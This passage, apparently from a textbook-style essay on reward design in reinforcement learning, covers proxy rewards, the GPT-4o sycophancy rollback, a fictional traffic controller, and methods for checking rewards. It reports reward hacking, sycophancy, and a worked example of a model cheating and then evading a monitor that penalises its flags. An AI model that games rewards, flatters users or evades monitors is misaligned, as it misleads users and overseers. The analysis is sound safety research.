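Here J(π, R̃) is the policy's expected proxy return, and μ is the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action. χ² measures how far the new policy's shares differ from the base policy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the base policy spends 1% of its time in some situation and the new policy spends 2%, χ² is about 0.01. If the new policy spends half its time there, χ² is about 24. The researchers proved a lower bound on the change in true reward, and the penalty required under that bound is smaller when the proxy and the true reward correlate more closely.

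The table gives the true reward each policy earned, where values closer to zero are better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with the penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

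Training on the proxy alone produced far worse results than keeping the base policy. The penalty prevented this in all three tasks, but it did not always make up for the missing metric. In the traffic and insulin tasks, training with the penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement over the base policy that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic task, where the proxy leaves out political cost, it achieved 11%, and the best of the six variants tested achieved 21%.

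One likely reason is that human drivers rarely stop indefinitely on a ramp, so staying close to their behaviour rules out the worst traffic policy. The timing of restrictions is a more ordinary decision, and staying close to past practice may not show which timing people will accept. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which a designer with an incomplete reward couldn't do.

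Much of this evidence comes from the same few simulations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) again uses the traffic and pandemic tasks.

Newer work also qualifies the idea that more capable systems exploit a reward more. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two small language models that solved tasks honestly for a while and then returned to reward hacking. On easier tasks, only the weaker model, which solved fewer of them honestly, relapsed. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to training at each step, both models relapsed sooner. Greater skill can therefore reduce hacking if it lets a model get enough reward from honest solutions, although a study of two small models can't show how widely this applies.

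### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

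Adding a metric can do this. Suppose, for example, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The order changes once user ratings have more than a third of the weight. None of these rewards has a term for sycophancy. The first two discourage it only because the primary signal happens to, and a designer who saw the ratings as extra information might not notice this protection shrinking.

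OpenAI's tests before release had the same gap. None of them tracked sycophancy, even though the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

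The user trial was also a poor check on the new reward signal. The measures OpenAI uses in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. If flattery raises ratings in training, it should raise them in the trial too. A test can reveal a missing metric only if it measures something the reward doesn't.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

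In the later post, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to introduce an optional early test with users and give more weight to its testers' judgement. Most of these changes affect oversight rather than the reward. That may be sensible for a quality that is hard to score, but training can still produce flattery, which the evaluations then have to catch.

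This is the company's own account, and the company describes its explanation as an early assessment. The account includes no results from training with and without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes.

### The diesel vehicles on Route 24

The GPT-4o case involved an outcome that nobody was tracking. In the fictional history of the Route 24 controller, Gilbert and colleagues describe an outcome that officials tracked but still neglected.

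On 1 April 2021, in version 0.4 of the report, Caltrans officials tell the public works departments of Berkeley and Oakland that the controller is "throttling" diesel vehicles near the exit. The three agencies add diesel throughput and congestion to the oversight metrics. They do not change the reward, because accidents and driver complaints have not increased.

In version 0.5, six weeks later, officials note a significant decline in both diesel throughput and diesel congestion at the exit. They make no substantial changes. Version 0.6 follows an emergency meeting on 12 June. Residents near Emeryville, a neighbouring city, have complained that more and more diesel vehicles are using their streets, bringing much more noise and slightly more air pollution. Officials review the earlier versions and conclude that the controller has been pushing these vehicles away from the exit. They do not yet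 have a fix for the controller, but they set up a task force to recommend changes by the second regular meeting from then.

The agencies chose a sensible group of vehicles to monitor but monitored them in the wrong place. If trucks leave the highway, throughput at the exit falls, which looks bad, and so does congestion, which looks good, but neither figure shows where the trucks went. In Pan's terms this is a scope error, and it affected the oversight metrics as well as the reward.

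The agencies also looked for complaints from the wrong people. A truck driver who finds an exit slow may take another road without knowing that a controller is responsible. The people who heard the trucks lived in a city that was not represented at the regular meetings. The report set no level at which a fall in diesel throughput would require action, so officials could note a significant decline without responding to it.

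One proposal before the task force is for Emeryville to restrict diesel vehicles on residential streets. The other is for the designers to change the training simulation so that the controller learns to handle these vehicles properly. The restriction would protect residents but leave drivers with a slow exit and fewer ways to avoid it. Changing the simulation deals with the cause, but it may still fail if the reward doesn't increase when the controller serves diesel vehicles well.

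### Finding what is missing

Designers can find missing outcomes by asking the people a system will affect, including those who will never use it. Residents near an exit could have told the designers that they cared about trucks on their streets. But people can't foresee everything a new system will do, and a consultation reaches only the groups its organisers think of. Designers can use Pan's three kinds of error to ask each group more specific questions, such as which streets, hours or vehicles the measurements leave out, and whether the group would accept speed as a substitute for travel time.

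Complaints reveal problems that nobody predicted, but they arrive after the harm has begun. They also come only from people who notice the harm, know whom to blame and have a way to complain. Sycophancy is especially hard to find this way, since some of the people it harms will enjoy the conversation. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the reward isn't missing a metric.

To check for a missing metric without waiting for complaints, the designer can train one policy with a candidate term and one without it, then compare them on a wide range of measurements, broken down by group and place. If the candidate outcome is much worse without the term, there is a trade-off between that outcome and what the reward already encourages. In the pandemic results, for example, the policy trained on the incomplete proxy had a true reward of −29.57, compared with −2.65 for the policy trained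 on the complete reward. The designer should repeat the comparison with larger networks and longer training, because a small network may not yet have learned the harmful behaviour.

This works only for outcomes that someone has already suspected. A broader method is to compare the new policy with a trusted one and investigate any large difference. Pan and colleagues tried to automate this with detectors that compare the two policies' actions. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, one detector scored 88% for policies whose reward ignored political cost but only 57% for those whose reward measured speed near the merge. Every detector they reported did poorly on at least one task.

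Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, put people in the place of the detector. In each round, the software trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its runs with runs by a trusted reference policy. A person says which run in each pair is better. The software then learns a correction g, so that the new reward is

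r̂(s, a, s′) = r̂_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where a is the action that takes the system from state s to state s′. The method tries to keep g near zero for pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. For the other pairs, it mainly lowers the reward for the run that the person disliked, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too generous to bad behaviour.

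Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that on Pan's tasks this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a whole reward from people's preferences. A mostly sound reward may need correcting in only a few situations. However, the comparisons came from a formula, not real people. A person can object only to what a recording shows, and a recording of the Route 24 exit wouldn't show the streets of Emeryville.

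### The objection that no list is complete

A designer may never find every metric that the reward should include. A robot penalised for breaking the vase can still damage a wall or short-circuit a socket, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify every such disruption. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards with contracts, which can't cover every situation either, and argues that misspecification is fundamental and not just a result of poor engineering. A person working under an incomplete contract usually knows that some actions are wrong even if the contract doesn't mention them, but a reinforcement-learning policy lacks this knowledge unless its designers supply it.

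One response is to penalise change in general instead of listing each harm, but Amodei and colleagues describe several difficulties with this. If the penalty depends on how much the room differs from its initial state, the robot will also resist changes made by other people. If it depends on what would have happened had the robot done nothing, someone has to define "nothing", which isn't obvious when the robot is already carrying a heavy box. The measure of change matters too, since a spinning fan could count as unchanged or as always changing. The penalty studied by Laidlaw and colleagues avoids some of these problems by using ordinary behaviour as the reference, but it recovered little of the benefit of including political cost.

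Designers can't prove that a reward is complete, but that doesn't excuse leaving out an outcome they know about or make every omission equally serious. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the damage depends on whether the omitted outcome competes with a rewarded one and how far it can fall. A designer can estimate both for the outcomes on an incomplete list and deal first with those that could fall furthest before anyone would step in. On Route 24, for example, more than ten weeks passed between the first report of throttling and the emergency meeting.

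## Metrics that are rightly left out

Adding a metric to the reward can count an outcome twice, penalise good behaviour or give the policy a number to manipulate. It can also make the metric less useful for checking the policy. In these cases it can be right to leave the metric out, as long as something else protects the outcome.

### Counting the same damage twice

Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward with one penalty for collisions and another for the cost of repairing the car. Both penalties include crash damage to the car. The designer can't simply drop either one, because the first also covers harm to other people and their property, and the second also covers ordinary wear.

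Suppose a car can't avoid either scraping a concrete post or hitting a parked scooter, with these invented costs:

| | Concrete post | Parked scooter |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the car | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Damage to other people's property | $0 | $3,500 |
| Actual total | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Total with the car's damage counted twice | $6,000 | $5,500 |

The post is the cheaper choice, but double counting makes the scooter look cheaper. A policy trained on this reward would protect its own car at the scooter owner's expense.

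Adjusting the weights doesn't fix the double counting. If the collision penalty has weight c and the repair penalty has weight m, damage to other people's property counts correctly only when c = 1, and wear counts correctly only when m = 1. Crash damage to the car then has a weight of c + m = 2.

Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and extra repairs to the car. The designer then deletes the extra repairs, because the repair penalty already includes them.

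Measuring damage with both sensor readings and repair bills can be more reliable than using only one, since a repair bill can reveal a scrape that the car's sensors missed. The designer can get that benefit by combining the two measures into a single estimate with a single weight. Separate penalties would count the same damage twice whenever both measures work.

A reward term can also duplicate an effect of the training method. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) leaves travel time out of a driving reward because discounting already makes early progress worth more than late progress. With a discount factor of 0.99, a point earned 100 steps later is worth only 0.37. Leaving the term out keeps the reward simpler, but it is fragile because researchers mostly discount rewards to help the algorithm learn, and someone who changes the factor for that reason also changes how much the car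 hurries.

### Rewarding a way of driving

Many of the behaviour terms in published driving rewards encourage good driving most of the time but discourage it in some situations. A penalty for leaving the centre of the lane stops a car from drifting, but a good driver moves over to give a cyclist more room. A penalty for changing lanes discourages weaving, but it also discourages changing lanes to keep clear of someone who is changing a tyre. A car that loses points for entering the oncoming lane may stay stuck behind a broken-down van.

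If the reward already measures progress and collisions, the main argument for such terms is that they make learning easier. Jaeger and colleagues tested what happens without them in CARLA, a driving simulator. Earlier rewards for CARLA, including the well-known Roach system's, add up points for matching a desired speed, position and orientation. Handwritten rules set these desired values, so a policy that finds a better way to drive than the rules can lose points for it.

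Roach's reward also had a loophole. A car stopped at a red light earns the full speed reward at every step, and lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one. Many stopped doing this with more training, but they still approached green lights unusually slowly.

The researchers removed the speed, position and orientation terms. Their reward at each step is

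r(t) = RC(t) × p₁(t) × p₂(t) × … − T

RC(t) is the percentage of the route the car completes in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and lower while it breaks the rule. A major infraction, such as a collision, ends the run. T subtracts one more point for a collision or running a red light, and is otherwise zero.

If a car covers 0.2% of its route in a step while speeding, and the speeding factor is 0.5, it earns 0.1 points. A stationary car earns nothing, however well it is positioned, and a car can't earn points forever by driving in a loop because each route is worth only 100 points.

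The table compares the two rewards using the same learning algorithm, PPO. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. The mini-batch size is the number of recorded steps PPO uses for each network update.

| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

At the smaller size, the behaviour terms helped, and a team that had stopped there would have concluded that it needed them. At the larger size, Roach's reward left the car standing still on many routes, since the car could earn points for position and orientation without moving. The two rewards' best results differ by four points, which is small compared with the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 3 for CaRL and 7 for Roach).

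The simpler reward mattered more because it worked with large mini-batches, which let the researchers collect data from many simulators in parallel. They trained a final version on 300 million steps, 30 times as many as earlier work, and it scored 64. Roach with its original settings scored 22, and Think2Drive, another reinforcement-learning system, scored 7. Most of that lead comes from the extra data and better training settings, not directly from the reward. PDM-Lite, a rule-based program, scored 73, but it receives advance information about which dangerous situation is coming.

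These results come from simulators that give the policy the exact position of everything around it. Jaeger and colleagues also had no human data on what feels comfortable in CARLA's cars, so they set wide limits on acceleration and similar quantities, and passengers might find the ride unpleasant. They suspect that algorithms based on Q-learning would struggle with a reward that provides so little guidance.

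The researchers also had to change the reward when they moved to nuPlan, a simulator in which every run lasts 15 seconds. A car that finished its route early could earn no more reward, so it had no incentive to avoid a crash. They added a constant bonus for every step the car survived, which serves the same purpose as the constant in the Project Flow formula.

### Limits instead of prices

Jaeger and colleagues treat collisions as a hard constraint, but ending the run after a crash works more like a penalty that progress can outweigh. A car that crashes halfway along its route keeps 50 points and loses one, while a car that never leaves its parking space gets zero. The reward therefore ranks crashing above staying parked, as did seven of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues checked this way.

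A true constraint stays outside the reward. Training looks for the policy π that does the following:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected return, as before. J_C(π) is the expected total of some cost, such as the number of near misses, and d is the most the designer will accept. With a fixed penalty, the designer chooses how much return a near miss is worth but not how many near misses result. A constraint lets the designer set the acceptable number, though the return given up to reach it can vary.

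Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of three policies. The designer either subtracts one point per near miss or limits them to three a day. Each delivery is worth one point at first and two points once demand rises.

| Policy | Deliveries per day | Near misses per day | Score at one point per delivery | Score at two points per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 1 | 9 | 19 |
| Medium | 14 | 3 | 11 | 25 |
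| Fast | 17 | 8 | 9 | 26 |

The fixed penalty favours the medium policy at first and the fast one after demand rises, even though near misses are as dangerous as before. The limit rules out the fast policy in both cases.

A common way to train under a constraint is to have the software raise a penalty while the average cost is above d and lower it while the average is below d. In the example, any penalty between 0.6 and 2 points per near miss favours the medium policy when a delivery is worth one point. When a delivery is worth two, the range is 1.2 to 4, so the old penalty of 1 is too low. The software can find a suitable penalty, but somebody still has to justify d.

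A limit on the average can also allow bad days. If the robot followed the slow policy five days a week and the fast one on the other two, it would average (5 × 1 + 2 × 8) / 7 = 3 near misses a day. That meets the limit, even though the robot has eight near misses on each of the two fast days. A designer who cares about the worst day needs a limit that applies to each day.

A constraint, like a legal limit on air pollution, doesn't reward the policy for doing better than required. It works best where damage starts suddenly at some threshold, or where people wouldn't accept more harm in exchange for any other benefit. Setting the limit d to zero doesn't always solve the problem, because a car may have to stay parked to be certain of never causing a collision.

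### What a strong incentive does to other work

Employers often use rules in place of bonuses for work that is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain this practice, and also why an employer may pay a fixed wage even when it can measure part of the job accurately. A bonus affects both how hard people work and which tasks they work on. Teachers paid for their students' test scores may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

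One of their examples is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the builder will happily work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and divide them as the owner asks. Suppose also that a day's work is worth $100 × √(hours on careful work × hours on speed). Four hours on each are then worth $100 × √16 = $400.

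Now the owner adds a bonus for speed. An hour of careful work tires the builder as much as an hour spent on speed but earns nothing extra, so the builder stops doing careful work. Even if the bonus gets the builder to work two more hours a day, the result is worth $100 × √(0 × 10) = $0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in a case like this, the best contract of the kind they study has no bonus.

The builder is an extreme case because the two kinds of work compete hour for hour and the job is worthless without care. For the teachers, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a more general formula. If test scores measure basic skills exactly and nothing measures the other teaching, the best bonus for basic skills is

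b = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more work on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more of the other teaching. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ comes from the teacher's own costs of effort. It gives the amount of other teaching that is lost for each extra unit of work on basic skills, so the bonus equals the value gained minus the value displaced. With B₁ = 10 and B₂ = 8, the best bonus is as follows:

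| Effect of an extra hour on basic skills | Best bonus |
|---|---|
| Half an hour more of the other teaching | 14 |
| No effect | 10 |
| Half an hour less | 6 |
| An hour and a half less | −2 |

In the last case, the school would ideally charge teachers for high scores. Since teachers could easily lower the scores on purpose, the practical choice is to pay no bonus.

A reward designer who leaves out an outcome that is hard to measure may therefore also have to lower the weights on measurable outcomes that compete with it. A coding model rewarded heavily for passing tests is in much the same position as the builder with a bonus for speed.

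But a builder on a fixed wage still takes some care, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's result depends on that. A policy that starts from random behaviour learns nothing without reward. Their argument applies better to a system that already behaves reasonably before reinforcement learning, because weaker incentives can only preserve existing habits. One example is a language model that has learned to write readable code from examples.

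Their model also suggests putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A designer could similarly train a policy only for the part of a task that the available metrics cover and leave the rest to people. This works only if the parts can be separated, and writing working code can't be separated from writing readable code.

### Signals that are noisy or easy to game

Recommender systems can choose from many measures, including clicks, likes, shares and comments. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, compare such signals by how well each shows that a user values the content, how hard it is for content producers to manipulate, and how much error there is in predicting it.

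Prediction error matters because the system has to rank an item before the user reacts to it. Suppose one post should score 0.1 higher than another. If each predicted score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the system puts the two posts in the wrong order about 41% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.05, that falls to about 8%. A signal that reflects users' values well can therefore produce worse rankings than a cruder one that is easier to predict.

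In the theoretical model by Milli and colleagues, both users and producers do better when the system gives more weight to signals that reflect value. Users also benefit when those signals have little noise, and producers benefit when they are hard to manipulate. More noise can either raise or lower producers' welfare. The weights that suit one group may therefore not suit the other, and the designer has to decide whose welfare they should serve.

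The researchers also used data on about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook to choose weights. The weights that were best for users gave them more value than weights chosen without accounting for noise. They also reduced misinformation and favoured better-quality websites, although the model wasn't designed to do either. This is encouraging, but data on past behaviour can't show how producers would respond if a platform adopted the weights.

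A designer who excludes every noisy or manipulable signal may have little left except clicks. The multitask argument then applies in full, because the system optimizes only what is easy to measure. Giving a noisy but meaningful signal a small weight is often better than dropping it. Manipulation is a stronger reason for exclusion than noise, because it can get worse as the weight rises, and collecting more data won't remove it.

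### Keeping a measure for checking

Some measures are more useful outside the reward because people need them to judge the trained system. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks and an automated monitor catches 80% of the cheating, flagging 8% of all tasks. The developers add a penalty for each flag, and after more training the monitor flags only 1%. The model may now cheat on 1.25% of tasks, with the monitor still catching 80% of the cheating. Or it may still cheat on 10%, but in ways the monitor catches only a tenth of the time. The developers can no longer tell from the flag rate whether the model has improved.

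Testing on new tasks can reveal whether a model has memorised the old ones, but a model that has learned to evade a monitor can evade it on new tasks too. To detect evasion, the developers need a different kind of measure, such as having a person carefully read a random sample. User ratings were a poor check on the GPT-4o update for the same reason.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines for developers. These include hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so that monitoring that reasoning remains useful, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

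Leaving a measure out of the reward to keep it as an independent check can weaken the reward, because the best check is often also the best description of what people want. Few doctors would leave survival out of a sepsis reward for this reason. In real treatment, a policy can't improve survival without keeping patients alive, so withholding it helps little. Withholding is more useful for measures that can improve while the outcome stays the same, such as a monitor's flags or users' ratings.

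### What protects an excluded outcome

A redundant term can be removed without leaving its outcome unmeasured, because another term still measures it. A lane-centring term can also be removed this way if the reward measures the outcomes that staying in the lane was supposed to achieve. The main objection to leaving out a metric is that the policy may sacrifice an outcome that no longer affects its reward, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, and this doesn't apply in either case.

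A designer can rightly leave a metric out of the reward because it is noisy, easy to manipulate or needed as a check. Something outside the reward then has to protect the outcome it measures.

A constraint can do this if the software can measure the outcome reliably during training. But a constraint is a poor choice for a measure the designer wants to keep as a check. A policy that must keep a monitor's flags below 1% has the same incentive to evade the monitor as one that loses points for each flag.

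The alternative is to monitor the measure outside training, set a threshold, and require a specific person to act when the measure crosses it. The officials responsible for the Route 24 traffic controller had oversight metrics, but they had no such threshold and no duty to act.

Choosing the threshold means balancing false alarms against delay. Suppose the operator of a recommender system finds that an average of 200 people close their accounts each day, with a standard deviation of 10, and sets an alarm at 220. If the daily numbers are independent and normally distributed, chance alone will set off the alarm about once every 44 days, and staff may start to ignore it. If the operator waits for two days in a row above 220, a false alarm should occur about once in five years, but a real problem will do harm for one more day before the alarm goes off.

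The person also needs the authority to stop the system, and it helps if the system stops without waiting for a decision. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines propose an alert that contacts someone on call and automatically pauses the affected training run. The pause limits the harm if that person is asleep or reluctant to interrupt an expensive run. But it also means that each false alarm interrupts training, which will tempt the developers to raise the threshold.

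Even a good alarm becomes less reliable if developers respond to it by retraining until it stops going off. Suppose an alarm misses one bad version in ten. If developers keep producing bad versions without fixing the cause, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Whoever responds to the alarm should therefore have to find its cause before anyone starts another run.

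## Testing the choice and recording the reasons

An alarm can detect a bad policy only after training has produced it. A designer can find many flaws in the reward before any training by calculating the reward for a few runs that people already agree are good or bad.

Knox and colleagues turned their review of driving papers into eight checks of this kind.

| Check | Warning sign | Result in the driving papers |
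|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward contains hints about how to behave, with no guarantee that the best policies stay the same | Clear hints in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | People agree that one run is better, and the reward ranks it lower | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people do | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Trained policies repeat a bad behaviour that earns reward | No catastrophic cases |
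| Missing outcomes | Nothing in the reward depends on an outcome people want | Not counted |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until the algorithm did well | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. Failing one of the last four is a reason to look more closely.

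The loophole check also helps distinguish a bad reward from bad learning. The designer takes a run with an undesirable behaviour, changes as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the two returns. Suppose a car sits through a green light. If setting off would have earned less, the reward is flawed, and if it would have earned more, the algorithm has failed to find the better run. Readers of a paper can make a similar comparison only if it reports returns, which three of the eight closely studied papers with hints in their rewards did.

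### Comparing a crash with a parked car

The seven rewards that failed the check on preference order gave more points to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked.

Designers can easily write such a reward by accident. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10 km route and loses 30 points for a crash. The car that crashes after 5 km earns 50 points and finishes with 20, while the parked car gets zero. Any penalty below 50 points wrongly ranks the crashing car above the parked one, but a designer who looks only at the formula may think 30 points, the value of 3 km of driving, is a serious deterrent.

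The reviewers calculated these returns without discounting. Most of the papers discounted rewards in training, which would generally make the problem worse, because the crash comes after the progress and so is discounted more heavily.

### Finding the break-even crash rate

A reward can rank the crash below the parked car and still be far too lenient. To find out how lenient, the designer looks for the chance of success p at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

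G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

If the designer in the example raises the crash penalty from 30 to 100 points, a successful trip still earns 100 points, but a trip that ends in a crash now earns 50 − 100 = −50. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even equation becomes 0 = 100p − 50(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3. A car that crashed on two trips out of three would therefore score as well as one that never moved. In three trips it would drive 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km and crash twice, or once every 10 km.

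Suppose the designer wants the car to stay parked unless it can drive a million kilometres per crash. That is just under 100,000 successful trips per crash, which together earn almost 10 million points, so the crashing trip has to score about −10 million. Few people would guess that figure from knowing that a successful trip earns 100.

For each of the nine driving rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated how many kilometres per crash a car must average for driving to score higher than parking, and they compared the results with estimates for American drivers. They estimated the crash rate of a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying that age group's rate by 37. Even the strictest reward would score driving above parking if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as that drunk driver.

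One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator may count every bump, though that is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. The break-even rate is the highest crash rate at which driving still scores better than parking, so a policy trained on a lenient reward may crash much less often if driving safely loses it little reward.

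A lenient crash penalty matters when driving more safely means giving up other reward. With 100 points for success and −50 for a crash, cutting the crash rate from 1% to 0.5% of trips raises the average return by 0.005 × 150 = 0.75 points. If the reward also gave one point for arriving a few minutes early, a policy could gain by driving faster, even if its crash rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%.

The main objection to a realistic crash penalty is that it could stop the car from learning. Early in training, a car that crashes on half its trips would average about −5 million points per trip under that penalty. Staying parked would score better, so the car would stop driving and never get the practice it needs. With −50 for a crash, the same car would average +25 and keep driving.

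Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or treat the leniency as temporary shaping, with a crash penalty that starts small and rises to its true value as the car improves. A fixed lenient penalty can't work well, because the penalty that discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how good the driver currently is. Designers still use the strict reward to define the task and to judge whether the finished policy is good enough.

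### Scoring agreement with people's rankings

Comparing two or three runs can show that a reward is wrong, but not how much of people's judgement it gets right. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of runs, the designer calculates the return of each, and the coefficient measures how far the two rankings agree:

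σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means that every pair is reversed.

The items can also be gambles. Suppose a person ranks a successful trip first, then staying parked, then a 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash, and finally a certain crash. With 100 points for success and −50 for a crash, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and reverse one, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. If the reward had valued the gamble and staying parked equally, σ would have been 5/√(6 × 5) ≈ 0.91.

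The coefficient weights every pair equally. A reward that matched the person's ranking on the gamble but put the parked car above the successful trip would also score 0.67. The first reward would produce a dangerous car and this one a useless car, so the designer has to check which pairs the reward ranks differently from the person, as well as the score.

Muslimani and colleagues proved that the score stays the same when the reward is multiplied by a positive number, or when potential-based shaping is added and the runs being compared have the same start. This shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from a run's total, so runs with the same start all shift by the same amount. If the starts differ, the order can flip. For example, if two runs earn 10 and 8 points and their starting potentials are 5 and 0, their shaped totals are 5 and 8.

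The researchers tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning, using the Hungry Thirsty grid. Participants saw 12 runs ranked by an "expert" and repeatedly chose which of two rewards better fitted the expert's preferences. They were counted as correct if the chosen reward led to better-performing policies when the researchers trained three related algorithms on each reward.

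| Information about each reward | Correct choices | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The reward only | 65% | 3.19 |
| The reward and its coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| The reward, its coefficient and a chart of the two rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

More than half of the participants did no better than chance when they saw only the reward. Six of the 11 took longer and made worse choices without the coefficient, although three others got everything right without it. Most preferred to have the chart as well, and one explained that it showed which runs the reward favoured.

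However, the expert rankings that helped the participants came from the task's own performance score, which also determined the correct answers, so they contained no mistakes and left out nothing that mattered. A real doctor or traffic engineer would be less consistent, and the study didn't count the time they would need to rank the runs.

The choice of runs also affects the result. In this small world, scores based on 12 runs correlated highly with scores based on 1,200. The researchers recommend runs that differ clearly in behaviour, and produced theirs by partly training policies on different rewards. If none of the runs contains a crash, a reward that doesn't penalise crashing can still score 1.

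### Setting weights with the coefficient

In the first study, people chose between finished rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the weights themselves, for a reward with eight terms on very different scales. The task was to land a simulated spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better run in each of 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of these pairs.

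Everyone could see the returns of both runs in each pair, and six of the 11 people could also see the coefficient. The researchers then trained policies on each person's final reward. On average, policies from the group that saw the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the group that didn't.

The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The second group's average and standard error were both 0.20, which for five people means that one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. One more success would have doubled the average. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

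The researchers also assumed that the eight terms were enough to describe what the expert wanted. That was reasonable for this game, because the reward supplied with it led to a landing on the pad every time. For a new task, the same assumption would skip the choice of metrics and leave only the weights to be chosen. The coefficient can still suggest that a metric is missing. If no combination of weights brings it close to 1, either the expert is inconsistent or cares about something that none of the terms measures.

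To reduce the work, Muslimani and colleagues also had software find the weights. It maximises a smooth version of the coefficient,

average of y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs in a pair, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if the person preferred the second, and α sets how quickly the score levels off. Because tanh never goes beyond −1 or 1, a pair that the reward gets badly wrong has almost no further influence. The usual method, called cross-entropy, keeps pushing hard on such pairs.

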